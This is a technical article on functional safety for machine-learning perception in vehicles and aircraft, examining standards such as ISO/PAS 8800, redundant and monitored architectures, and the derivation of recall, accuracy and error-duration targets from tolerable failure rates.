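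*What's Really Different with AI?* notes that safety analyses and system-level requirements must be complete before the ISO/PAS 8800 AI safety lifecycle starts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for depending on someone having already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates or similar targets and assigned them to the AI component. In that paper's view, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open how to verify and quantify the requirements in practice.

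AMLAS depends on the same earlier work, so a team could follow both documents properly and still start from a guessed target. This is hardly a fault in either document, since both state where they start. However, a certificate of conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 would provide little evidence of the quality of the requirements the vehicle team handed down.

ISO lists the 2024 edition of ISO PAS 8800 as due for revision into an International Standard. On 16 March 2026, it abandoned a plan to add *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) as a second PAS. On 7 October 2026, it registered two projects for International Standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) on definitions and concepts and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) on general requirements. The abandoned Part 2 focused mainly on ML, whereas the new one is meant to apply to any AI technology,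 and details for ML are to follow in later parts. Registration is an early step, so the 2024 text remains the one to use for now. A companion report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), has been in preparation since June.

### Classifying the role and the technology

Before choosing a design, engineers can ask how directly safety depends on the AI and how well existing standards fit it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024 for all industries, has a scale for each question. The usage level describes the role of the AI:

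| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, for example for diagnostics, but without making such decisions |
| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety-related system, with automatic decisions (B1) or without (B2) |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
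| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate, so that it cannot affect it |

The technology class describes the available methods. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the required properties. In Class III, engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of methods.

The class depends on the problem as well as the technology. A small trained function with two bounded inputs might belong in Class I, because engineers can examine its output across the whole input range. They cannot do this for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images, so it belongs in Class II or III, depending on whether methods such as testing on images and monitoring are sufficient. Establishing whether they are is a large part of the safety case, so the class is a poor starting point for the argument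 in the cases where engineers most need help. Classifying a design can still show early that it depends on methods that do not exist.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not use the levels and classes, but explains how they relate to its guidance. Some AI technologies need only ISO 26262, which matches Class I. The guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 is for AI that performs a vehicle function or acts as a safety mechanism, which together correspond to levels A1, A2 and C. Whether it applies depends on whether the AI receives a safety requirement. A successor to the technical report appears to be under way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2024), which has the same main title, entered the work programme in May 2024 as a technical specification with examples of application.

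The usage level depends partly on the system's design. A network that steers a car with nothing to check it is at A1. If a conventional safety function can always overrule the network, engineers may be able to classify it as C, because its errors then affect safety only by triggering that function more often.

### One channel or several

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) works through the design options for aircraft. Aviation has its own scale of rigour, the Development Assurance Level (DAL), from A to E. Unlike in the ASIL scale, A is the most demanding level.

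The simplest design is a single channel, in which the ML component performs the function alone and therefore inherits all the function's safety requirements, including the permitted failure rate and the DAL. Fenn and colleagues say there is no broadly accepted way to determine an ML component's rate of dangerous failures, and no agreed way to show that it has reached a given level of assurance. They know of one claim to have determined such failure rates for a safety-critical aviation application, but those who made the claim withheld the essentials of the method. They conclude that a single channel may be acceptable where the safety requirements are minimal, perhaps because the system has a very limited use, but is unlikely to be acceptable where the requirements are moderate or higher.

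A second channel can share a safety requirement, an approach known in ISO 26262 as ASIL decomposition. Engineers may replace an ASIL D requirement with two redundant requirements rated C and A, B and B, or D and QM. They keep the original level in brackets, so B(D) means a part developed to level B as its share of a D requirement. Each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be independent enough that no single cause can defeat both and a failure in one does not spread to the other. Decomposition reduces the rigour of development for each part but does not change the limit on random hardware failures for the whole safety goal.

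If a radar channel and a camera channel can each stop the car for a pedestrian, the network behind the camera might need to meet only B(D), or even QM(D) if the radar channel meets D in full. The required independence is hard to achieve, though. Two networks that read the same camera both lose their view when mud covers the lens. Separate cameras solve that problem, but both networks still face the same difficult scenes.

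Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 1 percent of pedestrians appear in fog, and that each of two detectors misses half of those and 0.5 percent of the rest. Each detector then misses about 1 percent of all pedestrians. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same person about once in 10,000 cases. But the chance that both miss is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025,

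or once in 400, which is 25 times as often. This calculation is generous, because it treats the two detectors' errors as independent within the fog. In general, if *p* is the chance of a miss in a given scene and both detectors find the same scenes hard, the chance that both miss is the square of the average *p* plus the variance of *p* between scenes. The more the difficulty varies, the less the second detector helps.

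Shared data can also make redundant networks fail in the same way. If two networks learn from the same images and those images contain no leftover lane markings from roadworks, both may follow the old line. If the people who labelled the images left out wheelchair users, both networks learn to ignore them. Image sets from two different companies can have the same gap if both companies worked from the same list of operating conditions. A mistake in the context can therefore defeat a redundant design even when its hardware and software are entirely separate.

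Two processors with separate power supplies and different code can pass a check for shared faults, yet the networks running on them can fail together in low sun without any fault. An engineer who considers only faults may overlook this. ASILs concern malfunctions, so splitting an ASIL between two models does not show that the models have different functional insufficiencies.

Channels that use different physical principles are more promising. For example, fog affects radar much less than it affects a camera. But the second channel must also be able to do the job, and radar cannot read a stop sign. A digital map could list the signs, but not one that a road crew put up this morning. For some tasks there is no obvious second channel that is both independent and good enough to satisfy the requirement alone.

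### A monitor that can overrule the model

In another common design, a simpler conventional program monitors the model and blocks outputs that fail its safety checks. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical allocation in which the monitor has to meet DAL A and the more complex function only DAL C. This design protects against wrong outputs but implicitly assumes that losing the function is less serious. That assumption may hold for an aid that a pilot can do without, but it doesn't hold for the only system that is steering.

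Where losing the function is dangerous, designers add a backup. Aviation guidance permits a main channel at DAL A with a backup at DAL C if the two are sufficiently independent. For ML, Fenn and colleagues consider the reverse, with the model at DAL C and a conventional backup at DAL A. The main channel must then detect its own failures and hand over. It is doubtful that a neural network can do this, because it can be wrong without any internal sign of error. Adding a separate monitor alongside the backup removes the need for the network to detect its own failures, but the monitor and backup must then both meet the full DAL of the function.

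Skoglund and colleagues apply a conventional monitor to the battery of an electric car. A trained model estimates the state of charge, the percentage of the battery's capacity that remains. If the estimate is too low, charging may continue too long and overheat the battery. The worst hazard they consider is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment. The monitor checks the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate in time to avoid thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably.

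The model still has to meet some requirements when a monitor is used. Skoglund and colleagues stress that the monitor has to handle every way the model can fail, or else the two share responsibility. They go through the usual failures of a sensor and assign each safety measure to the monitor or to the model. The model still has to deal with estimates that are stuck at a plausible value, oscillate or are off by a constant amount, and with sensor inputs that are out of range. An estimate stuck at 60 percent, for instance, passes any check that only tests whether the value lies between 0 and 100.

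A battery is also a favourable case, because its voltage and temperature can be measured and have known safe limits. A monitor for a pedestrian detector has no such limits to check. To recognise that the detector has missed someone, it would have to detect that person itself. Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are also trained models, so assuring them involves the same difficulties as assuring the model they monitor.

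Fenn and colleagues set out what current aviation practice would demand if the monitor, the switch and the backup all have to meet DAL A:

- The ML function must itself reach at least DAL C, and designers may claim this reduction only once. If they have already used it at a higher level of the design, they can't use it again here.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the ML function in all operating conditions.
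- No failure of the ML function may cause the monitor to fail.

They believe that engineers may be able to meet the third condition by isolating the monitor, but are unsure whether the first two are feasible. So even with a perfect monitor, the model would need a level of assurance that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate. The second condition is also demanding. If a model produces a dangerous output once in 100 hours and the monitor catches 99.9 percent of them, one gets through every 100,000 hours. To match the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour that ISO 26262 sets for hardware failures behind an ASIL D goal, the monitor could miss only one dangerous output in a million.

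The monitor's position also matters. Developers usually process camera images before the model receives them, and giving the monitor the same processed images is convenient, but a processing error can then mislead both. Either the shared software must meet the monitor's DAL, or the monitor needs its own path from the sensor. Some designers would go further and give it a separate sensor, for example to recognise darkness when the model has learned only from daylight images. Fenn and colleagues cite the opposing view that the monitor should use the same inputs as the main system, because the main system will surely have better sensors and perception than any monitor. A poor independent sensor can miss dangers that the main one would detect, while a shared sensor reintroduces the common cause of failure that the monitor was meant to guard against. Which is worse depends on whether the model's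 likely errors come from bad images or from misreading good ones.

Bloomfield and colleagues divide monitoring into three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and add recovery actions. This suits a car better than a single check. An environment guard might detect that it is too dark, a health guard that the camera has overheated, and a behaviour guard that the planned path leaves the road. Their template requires a separate justification that the guards are adequate together. In Tempe, Uber permitted tests on the road and the system reported no fault, so only a behaviour guard could have helped. It would have needed evidence, independent of the predictor, that the woman was crossing.

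A conventional program can also alter the model's output instead of blocking it. Fenn and colleagues discuss a proposal to enlarge every box that a detector draws, by a factor based on the detector's IoU in training (the overlap between its boxes and the true ones). Its inventors proved that, for the IoU values obtained in training, the enlarged box always contains the whole object. This could prevent a car from passing too close to a pedestrian whose arm lies outside the original box. It cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, so the model must still meet the requirement to detect people. The proof also doesn't cover cases where the overlap is lower on the road than it was in training.

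### A function with no ASIL that can still cause harm

Either a split into D and QM or an attentive driver can leave a model with a QM rating. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), all at the chip maker Qualcomm, argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that a team would be wrong to conclude from this rating that the model needs no further safety work.

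Their example is hands-off driving, a feature that steers the car on certain motorways while the driver supervises. Perception software decides whether the car is within the ODD before offering the feature. In the scenario they analyse, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, where the feature is not meant to work. The software wrongly determines that the car is on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path and steers the car out of its lane into another vehicle or an object.

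For unintended activation, Abbaspour and colleagues rate severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2. The ratings add up to 6, which gives QM, and their analysis describes the matter as "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for activating the feature in the right place. They then assess the same feature under ISO 21448, again rating severity S2 and controllability C2 but giving no exposure rating. Because both values are above zero, the team has to assess the remaining risk, whatever the ASIL.

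The QM classification depends on fine judgements, because raising either the exposure or the controllability rating by one step would give ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know the exact conditions under which hands-off driving is safe, which is also a reason to doubt that they could normally control the situation. The example therefore supports both examining QM components for functional insufficiencies, as the paper recommends, and reconsidering whether this component should have been QM.

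Abbaspour and colleagues explicitly assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion so that they can demonstrate the next steps. They don't measure how often the software mistakes its location or how often a crash would follow, so the paper does not show that the feature is unacceptably dangerous. Their case does show that a QM rating is not enough to establish that the risk is acceptable under ISO 21448, but it can't show how many QM components have a serious problem.

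They use the assumed excess to derive a requirement that the car use diverse sensing to make sure it is within the ODD. They then derive nine requirements for the perception module. For example, the module must combine GPS, camera and radar. If its confidence that the car is within the ODD falls below 0.80, the car must begin alerting the driver and slowing down within 100 milliseconds. They present the list as a proof of concept and do not derive the thresholds from a tolerable rate of crashes.

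One requirement shows why that derivation is needed. At least 99 percent of the module's classifications of whether the car is inside the ODD must be correct, and it may make no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. If the module classifies its position five times a second, the minimum rate that Abbaspour and colleagues set for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The first limit permits 1,800 errors and the second permits one. The two limits would match only if a single false classification could last for 1,800 readings, or six minutes, which is plenty of time for a driver on the wrong road to accept the offer and let go of the wheel.

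## Turning a tolerable failure rate into model targets

To derive limits like those for hands-off driving from a tolerable crash rate, engineers would translate a failure rate for the whole car into something a developer can measure on labelled images, such as recall. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) report in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on writing ML safety requirements or tracing them back to the system.

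Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, try to supply the missing steps for a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. They call their case study the first detailed one of its kind, which is slightly overstated because Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, had already derived requirements for a pedestrian detector, including one to place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. But as Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out in *The missing link* (2021), that earlier work has no general approach for connecting the car's requirements to the detector's.

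### From the car to the lane detector

The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. A trained model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to calculate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. Overtaking is out of scope.

| Level | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour |
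| Perception | Lateral error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate old lane markings only briefly | 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Avoid long runs of frames without a detection | Fewer than 94 consecutive inputs |
| Model | Classification accuracy | At least 0.889 |
| Model | Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Model | Precision | Above 0.995 |
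| Model | Mean squared error of correct detections | Below 0.66 m |

This is only one chain of requirements. In a study of a generic lane-centring system under ISO 26262, NHTSA lists five vehicle-level safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

Perception receives 47 percent of the car's failure budget. A car in the middle of its lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres for everything else that can push it sideways. The paper does not give the camera's frame rate, but 94 inputs match 0.94 seconds at 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, and the car travels 44 metres in that time.

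A limit on both size and duration makes sense for steering, because the car needs time to drift. *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety metric for lane detection, combines them too. It derives the tolerable deviation from the lane and vehicle widths, and lowers the safety score only if the deviation persists over a minimum distance.

The perception requirement still has two gaps. It permits an error of any size for 143 frames, even one that places the lane centre in the next lane. A single good frame also resets the count, so 143 bad frames, one good one and another 143 bad ones would comply.

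At the component level, Shahbeigi and colleagues add requirements for false detections, missed markings and combinations of errors over time. One requirement uses a length of 30 cm to exclude road debris and fragments of worn paint. They class three errors as the most critical: detecting a marking that does not exist, detecting a marking closer than it really is, and missing a marking. They rank detecting a marking too far away as less critical, which is hard to justify. The lane centre lies midway between the two markings, so an error of 1.32 metres in one marking's position shifts the centre by 0.66 metres, whether the error is inwards or outwards. In the lane-keeping example from Smith and colleagues, the car crossed a boundary that appeared too far away.

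### A template for component requirements

Engineers often write requirements in a fixed sentence pattern. In one such pattern, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, the lane detector's requirement is to send lane positions to the tracker whenever markings are visible. A detector that sends wrong positions half the time would satisfy this requirement.

Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore extend an existing template for deterministic components. Their version has places for:

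- the context, meaning the part of the ODD in which the requirement applies
- the condition, such as visible lane markings
- the metric, the relation and the acceptance criterion, such as "lateral error", "at most" and "0.66 m"
- the number of inputs over which to judge the result
- the probability of failure
- the confidence

Using the figures from the case, a requirement might read: "On a dry motorway in sunshine, when markings are visible, the lateral error shall not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive inputs, with a failure probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a confidence of 90 percent."

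The number of inputs is probably the most useful addition, because the writer must then decide whether one bad frame matters. The confidence entry is less clear, because Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often the condition must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement. An entry of 90 percent could therefore mean that a limit holds 90 percent of the time or that engineers are 90 percent sure it always holds, which are very different claims. They leave the details to later work.

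The example sentence also omits the unit of exposure, so 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ could be per hour or per sequence, and it does not state how errors in successive frames depend on each other. The template has no separate place for either. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) compares natural language, user stories, diagrams, formal methods and the use of data as requirements, and proposes a tabular format. A table would suit the lane detector, since reviewers notice an empty cell more easily than a missing phrase.

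### Partial operational domains

The context entry refers to a partial operational domain (POD), which is a subset of the ODD. The first, POD0, has sunny weather, and POD1 has rain instead. Shahbeigi and colleagues represent each POD as a tree with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. They merge these trees until the result covers every condition relevant to the model. Attributes that do not affect the model, which might include air temperature, stay in the ODD with a tag so reviewers can see that someone considered them.

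Each model requirement then applies to a list of PODs. Robustness here means that the model keeps meeting its performance requirements as conditions vary, whereas AMLAS develops performance and robustness requirements separately. The case study sets accuracy, recall and precision targets for POD0 only, although the higher-level perception requirement covers the whole ODD.

Merging trees can give a false impression of coverage. Suppose one POD has sun by day, another rain by day and a third clear weather by night. The merged tree contains sun, rain, day and night, but nobody has examined rain at night. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so the engineers need to exclude irrelevant attributes early. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), which Shahbeigi and colleagues cite for this choice, models the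 factors that degrade a camera's images and how those factors combine.

The failure budget also needs a rule on whether the limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is an average over all driving or applies separately in each POD. If it is an average, the rate could be 100 times higher in a condition that occurs 1 percent of the time. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave data requirements to future work, whereas BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) follows its stop-sign example through the phases of the AI safety lifecycle.

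### How the accuracy target depends on correlation

Suppose a lane detector processes 100,000 frames and gets 2,700 of them wrong. Its accuracy is 0.973 whether the errors are scattered singly or come in 18 runs of 150 frames. Scattered errors never approach the limit of 143 consecutive wrong frames, but the runs violate it 18 times in less than 17 minutes.

Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise this problem and divide errors into systematic ones, which always persist until someone removes the cause, and semi-systematic ones, which may persist because successive images are similar. For semi-systematic errors, they assume that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and require the cumulative failure probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The resulting target is a per-frame error rate below 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973.

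The case study leaves the full derivation to a later paper, but the published numbers are enough to reconstruct it. The calculations below are a reconstruction and do not appear in the case study.

If errors were independent, the probability of 143 in a row would be the per-frame error rate *p* multiplied by itself 143 times:

*p*¹⁴³ < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so *p* < 0.86.

A detector that was wrong 86 percent of the time would meet the target. Nobody would accept such a detector, so the independence assumption clearly cannot be used alone to set a target. Now let each factor be 1.05 times the one before:

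*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so *p* < 0.027.

This reproduces the paper's figure, but some of the factors are too large to be probabilities. The factors start at 0.027, pass 1 at the 76th frame, and end at about 28, so *p* must be very small to compensate. Capping them at 1, which means an error in the next frame is certain, raises the bound on *p* to about 0.24.

The growth factor of 1.05 is itself an assumption. Another simple model gives the first frame an error probability of *p* and each later frame a fixed probability *r* of being wrong if the frame before it was wrong. The probability of 143 errors is then *p* × *r*¹⁴². The same limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ now allows very different error rates:

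| Assumption about successive errors | Highest permitted error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86 |
| Chance grows by 5 percent per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 |
| Chance grows by 5 percent per frame, uncapped | 0.027 |
| An error continues with probability 0.95 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| An error continues with probability 0.99 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One error means that all 143 frames are wrong | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

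At 100 frames a second, a continuation probability of 0.99 means that errors last one second on average. A patch of glare or a stretch of worn paint could easily cause an error that long. In this model, an error rate of 0.027 is low enough only if errors last less than about nine frames, or 0.09 seconds, on average. So 0.027 looks cautious next to 0.24, but could be far too lenient on a real road. The choice of correlation model affects the target much more than any of the numbers in the derivation.

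Treating the model's errors as systematic failures does not solve the problem either. Shahbeigi and colleagues write that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and requires the team to repeat the safety process. But a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, so every error on a stored test image is reproducible. Taken literally, the rule would forbid all errors, while the accuracy target permits an 11 percent error rate. The team needs a narrower definition of systematic failure, perhaps based on whether an error persists through a sequence or recurs under a recognisable condition.

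### Per sequence or per hour

As worded, the derivation applies 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to one sequence of 143 frames. But that number is about 13 percent of perception's budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which suggests that it was originally the detector's share of that hourly budget.

The two readings imply very different risks. At 100 frames a second, an hour contains 360,000 frames, or about 2,500 separate blocks of 143. A failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per block gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is about 320 times perception's budget and 150 times the whole car's. This is an undercount because it misses runs of errors that begin in one block and end in the next.

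If the limit is per hour, a harmful run could begin at almost any of the 360,000 frames, so a cautious engineer would allow a probability of only 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each starting point. The highest permitted per-frame error rate then falls from 0.86 to 0.79 for independent errors, and from 0.24 to 0.17 for capped growth. These changes are small because multiplying 143 probabilities makes the result very sensitive to each one. But if one error means the whole sequence is wrong, the permitted rate falls by the full factor of 360,000. An engineer using an optimistic correlation model could therefore overlook a mistake in the unit that has an enormous effect under a realistic model.

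### Breaks between the component and the model

Further problems appear when Shahbeigi and colleagues turn the component requirements into recall, precision and localisation targets.

The model may report no marking in at most 0.798 of frames. This share includes both missed markings and frames that contain none, since the tracker has to extrapolate in either case. The limit is set so that the probability of 94 frames all having no reported marking is 0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which assumes that frames are independent. The uncapped growth formula that produced 0.027 would give 0.083 here, so the derivation uses two incompatible assumptions about the same stream of images. Independence is least plausible where the road has no markings for hundreds of metres. The developers cannot fix that by improving the model, because the road determines how many frames have no markings to detect.

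The accuracy target also departs from the derivation. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate a minimum accuracy of 0.973 but choose 0.889 as a practical lower bound, citing "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This permits an error rate of 0.111, about four times the calculated limit. A mitigation could justify the difference, but the derivation would have to show how much it contributes. Using validation results is more worrying, because the model's measured performance then helps set the standard for judging it.

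The recall target is also too low for the calculated limit. On a motorway where every frame contains markings, a recall of 0.910 allows the model to miss them in 9 percent of frames, but the limit for misses and false detections together is 2.7 percent. A model that only just meets the recall and precision targets stays within that limit only if at least about 70 percent of frames contain no markings. The accuracy target of 0.889 has no effect, because a model that meets the other two targets has an accuracy of at least 0.906 whatever the mix of frames.

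Shahbeigi and colleagues require an average mean squared error below 0.66 metres for correct detections, to match the lateral limit. But squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres. Even with the units corrected, an average does not bound the largest error. If 9,850 frames have an error of 0.1 metres and 150 consecutive frames have an error of 1.5 metres, the mean squared error is only about 0.04 m², but the model has exceeded the lateral limit for longer than the 143 frames allowed.

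A perception contract addresses this problem by bounding the error itself. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have used such contracts to verify a vision-based lane-keeping system, drone landing and formation flight. The paper aims to correct a perception module's output so that the controlled system stays within its safety limits. Engineers can use the contract's bound as the worst case in their steering calculations. Developers still have to show how reliably the network stays within that bound, because the paper notes that lane-detection networks come without error specifications.

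### Two derivations that start from a sequence

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) converts a tolerable failure rate to a single-image target more explicitly, for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The safety assessment permits the alert to malfunction 10⁻³ times per flight hour and allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this allocation because there are two signs per flight on average, and uses the result, 2 × 10⁻⁴, as the limit per taxi operation.

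The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. Pai treats the images as independent and calculates

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

where *p* is the chance of missing the sign in one image and C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ permits *p* up to 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1, so the required recall is 0.9. An earlier study of the same system used a Poisson distribution and a threshold of five detections, and arrived at 0.19.

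Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for writing the requirements as long as testers verify them on real, correlated sequences. This argument holds only if the testers verify the limit for the whole sequence. Suppose a model with a recall of 0.9 either detects a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. It meets the recall target exactly, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. A supplier who received only the recall target would have no reason to check for this.

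Salay and colleagues define the harmful sequence first. They combine a driving situation with a pattern of errors that can make the car behave dangerously in it. The risk of a crash is then

P(situation) × P(error pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both).

In their example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and a lidar detector supplies 10 frames a second. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses. They find from physics and simulation that interrupting braking for another five frames can cause a crash. They treat any 14 misses during the approach as harmful, consecutive or not. This is cautious, because two separate groups of nine misses would be harmless, but it prevents a single good frame from resetting the count.

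The longest approach lasts 55 frames. Salay and colleagues tested the detector on frames with a car ahead and separated crowded scenes from the rest. After allowing for sampling error, they used miss rates of 0.067 for ordinary scenes and 0.110 for crowded ones. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones. Weighting these probabilities by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a total of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes account for almost 90 percent of that total. Their measured miss rate was slightly lower than that of ordinary scenes, but only 67 test frames were crowded, so the allowance for sampling error was larger.

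The independence assumption is again the weak point. The paper explains that rain may disturb separate frames independently, but a car with an unusual reflective surface remains unusual in every frame. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach, those misses alone would add 10⁻³ to the failure rate per approach, ten times the calculated total. Salay and colleagues therefore suggest different formulas for typical and unusual cars.

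The paper's final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ applies to a single frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, it corresponds to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. The paper does not make this conversion. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after any 14 misses, so it does not predict that the car would crash this often. But the hourly figure is about 800,000 times too high to support a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

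### A procedure for setting the target

These cases suggest an order of work that would have exposed most of the problems before anyone chose a recall figure.

1. Fix the unit of exposure. The team keeps the vehicle's limit in failures per hour and writes down every conversion from it, including the frame rate, the number of encounters per hour and the share of time in each condition. Durations should be in seconds or metres as well as frames. If a supplier replaced a camera running at 100 frames a second with one running at 30, a limit of 143 frames would grow from 1.43 to 4.8 seconds, and the car would travel about 148 metres.

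2. Define the harmful error sequence. The engineers of the encompassing system have to do this, because it depends on the tracker, the controller and the brakes. For lane centring, they could inject errors of various sizes and lengths into a simulation and record which ones take a wheel across the line. The definition should include interrupted runs and very large errors of short duration.

3. Measure the correlation. Developers run the model on continuous drives and record how long its errors last, separately for conditions such as glare, rain and worn markings. They can then choose a formula for each condition and check it against the observed runs. The longest runs will be rare, so showing statistically that the model meets the target is a separate task.

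4. Weight errors by hazard. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which reuses the stopped-car example, counts a missed car as hazardous only within a defined region of interest. A metric like this prevents thousands of easy detections elsewhere from hiding the dangerous misses. But before the team ignores an error as harmless, it has to check every part of the system that uses the output. In Tempe, changes of label could have looked harmless to anyone who did not know that they erased the object's history.

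5. Record the justification for each number. Shahbeigi and colleagues link every model requirement to a paragraph explaining where it came from, and those links make it possible to trace 0.027 to the growth factor and find the flaw. The record should also include the assumptions about correlation, the reason for any departure from the calculated value, and the changes that would make the number invalid. For the 143-frame limit, those changes include a higher speed, a narrower lane and a new steering controller.

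## Carrying the requirement into operating conditions, data and labels

The people who collect and label images largely decide what a model learns, so they too must know the target set for the model. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a stop-sign detector through this stage for BSI, the British standards body. A camera on a self-driving car supplies the images, other software prepares them, and the detector draws a box around each sign and classifies it. Paterson and colleagues use the same example to explain AMLAS, sometimes in more detail.

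| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Miss no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 percent of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Report a stop sign where none exists in less than 1 percent of frames |
| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
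| MLR2 | Meet MLR1 across listed ranges of weather, lighting and sign condition |

SR stands for safety requirement and MLR for machine learning requirement. Each row should guarantee the rows it replaces, but in this example none does. Hawkins describes the case as a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat, so later passes could close some of the gaps.

### From missed signs to frames

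Paterson and colleagues suggest basing the permitted number of misses on a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. Neither publication gives either number. If the limit were one miss and the car met 500 signs, it could miss 0.2 percent of them.

The 80 metres in SR1 depend on the car's speed and brakes, like the 50 metres in the pedestrian-crossing example. With the same half-second reaction time and wet-road braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop within 80 metres from speeds up to about 84 km/h, so 80 metres is not enough for a car travelling at the limit on a 60 mph (97 km/h) British country road.

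The 95 percent figure is harder to connect to the limit on missed signs. A detector that misses one sign in twenty entirely but finds the others in every frame can still detect signs in 95 percent of frames. With the figures above, it misses 25 signs per 1,000 miles, against a limit of one. A detector can also fail SR1 when it may be safe. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s records 120 frames over 80 metres. A detector that finds every sign in every other frame fails SR1, but it may be safe if the car needs only ten detections before it brakes.

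Slow traffic also raises the percentage without making any approach safer. A car that queues for 20 seconds with the sign in full view adds 600 easy frames, as many as five complete approaches at 20 m/s.

A requirement based on the number of signs detected would avoid both problems. For example, it might require detecting at least 499 in 500 signs, each in ten frames before the car comes within 60 metres of it. A car travelling at 20 m/s can just stop in 60 metres on a wet road.

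SR2 covers false detections, which can make the car stop for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Hawkins writes that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. A supplier could read this as allowing false detections in up to 99 percent of frames, or as banning only those made with more than 99 percent confidence. The version in the table follows Paterson and colleagues, who limit false detections to less than 1 percent of frames.

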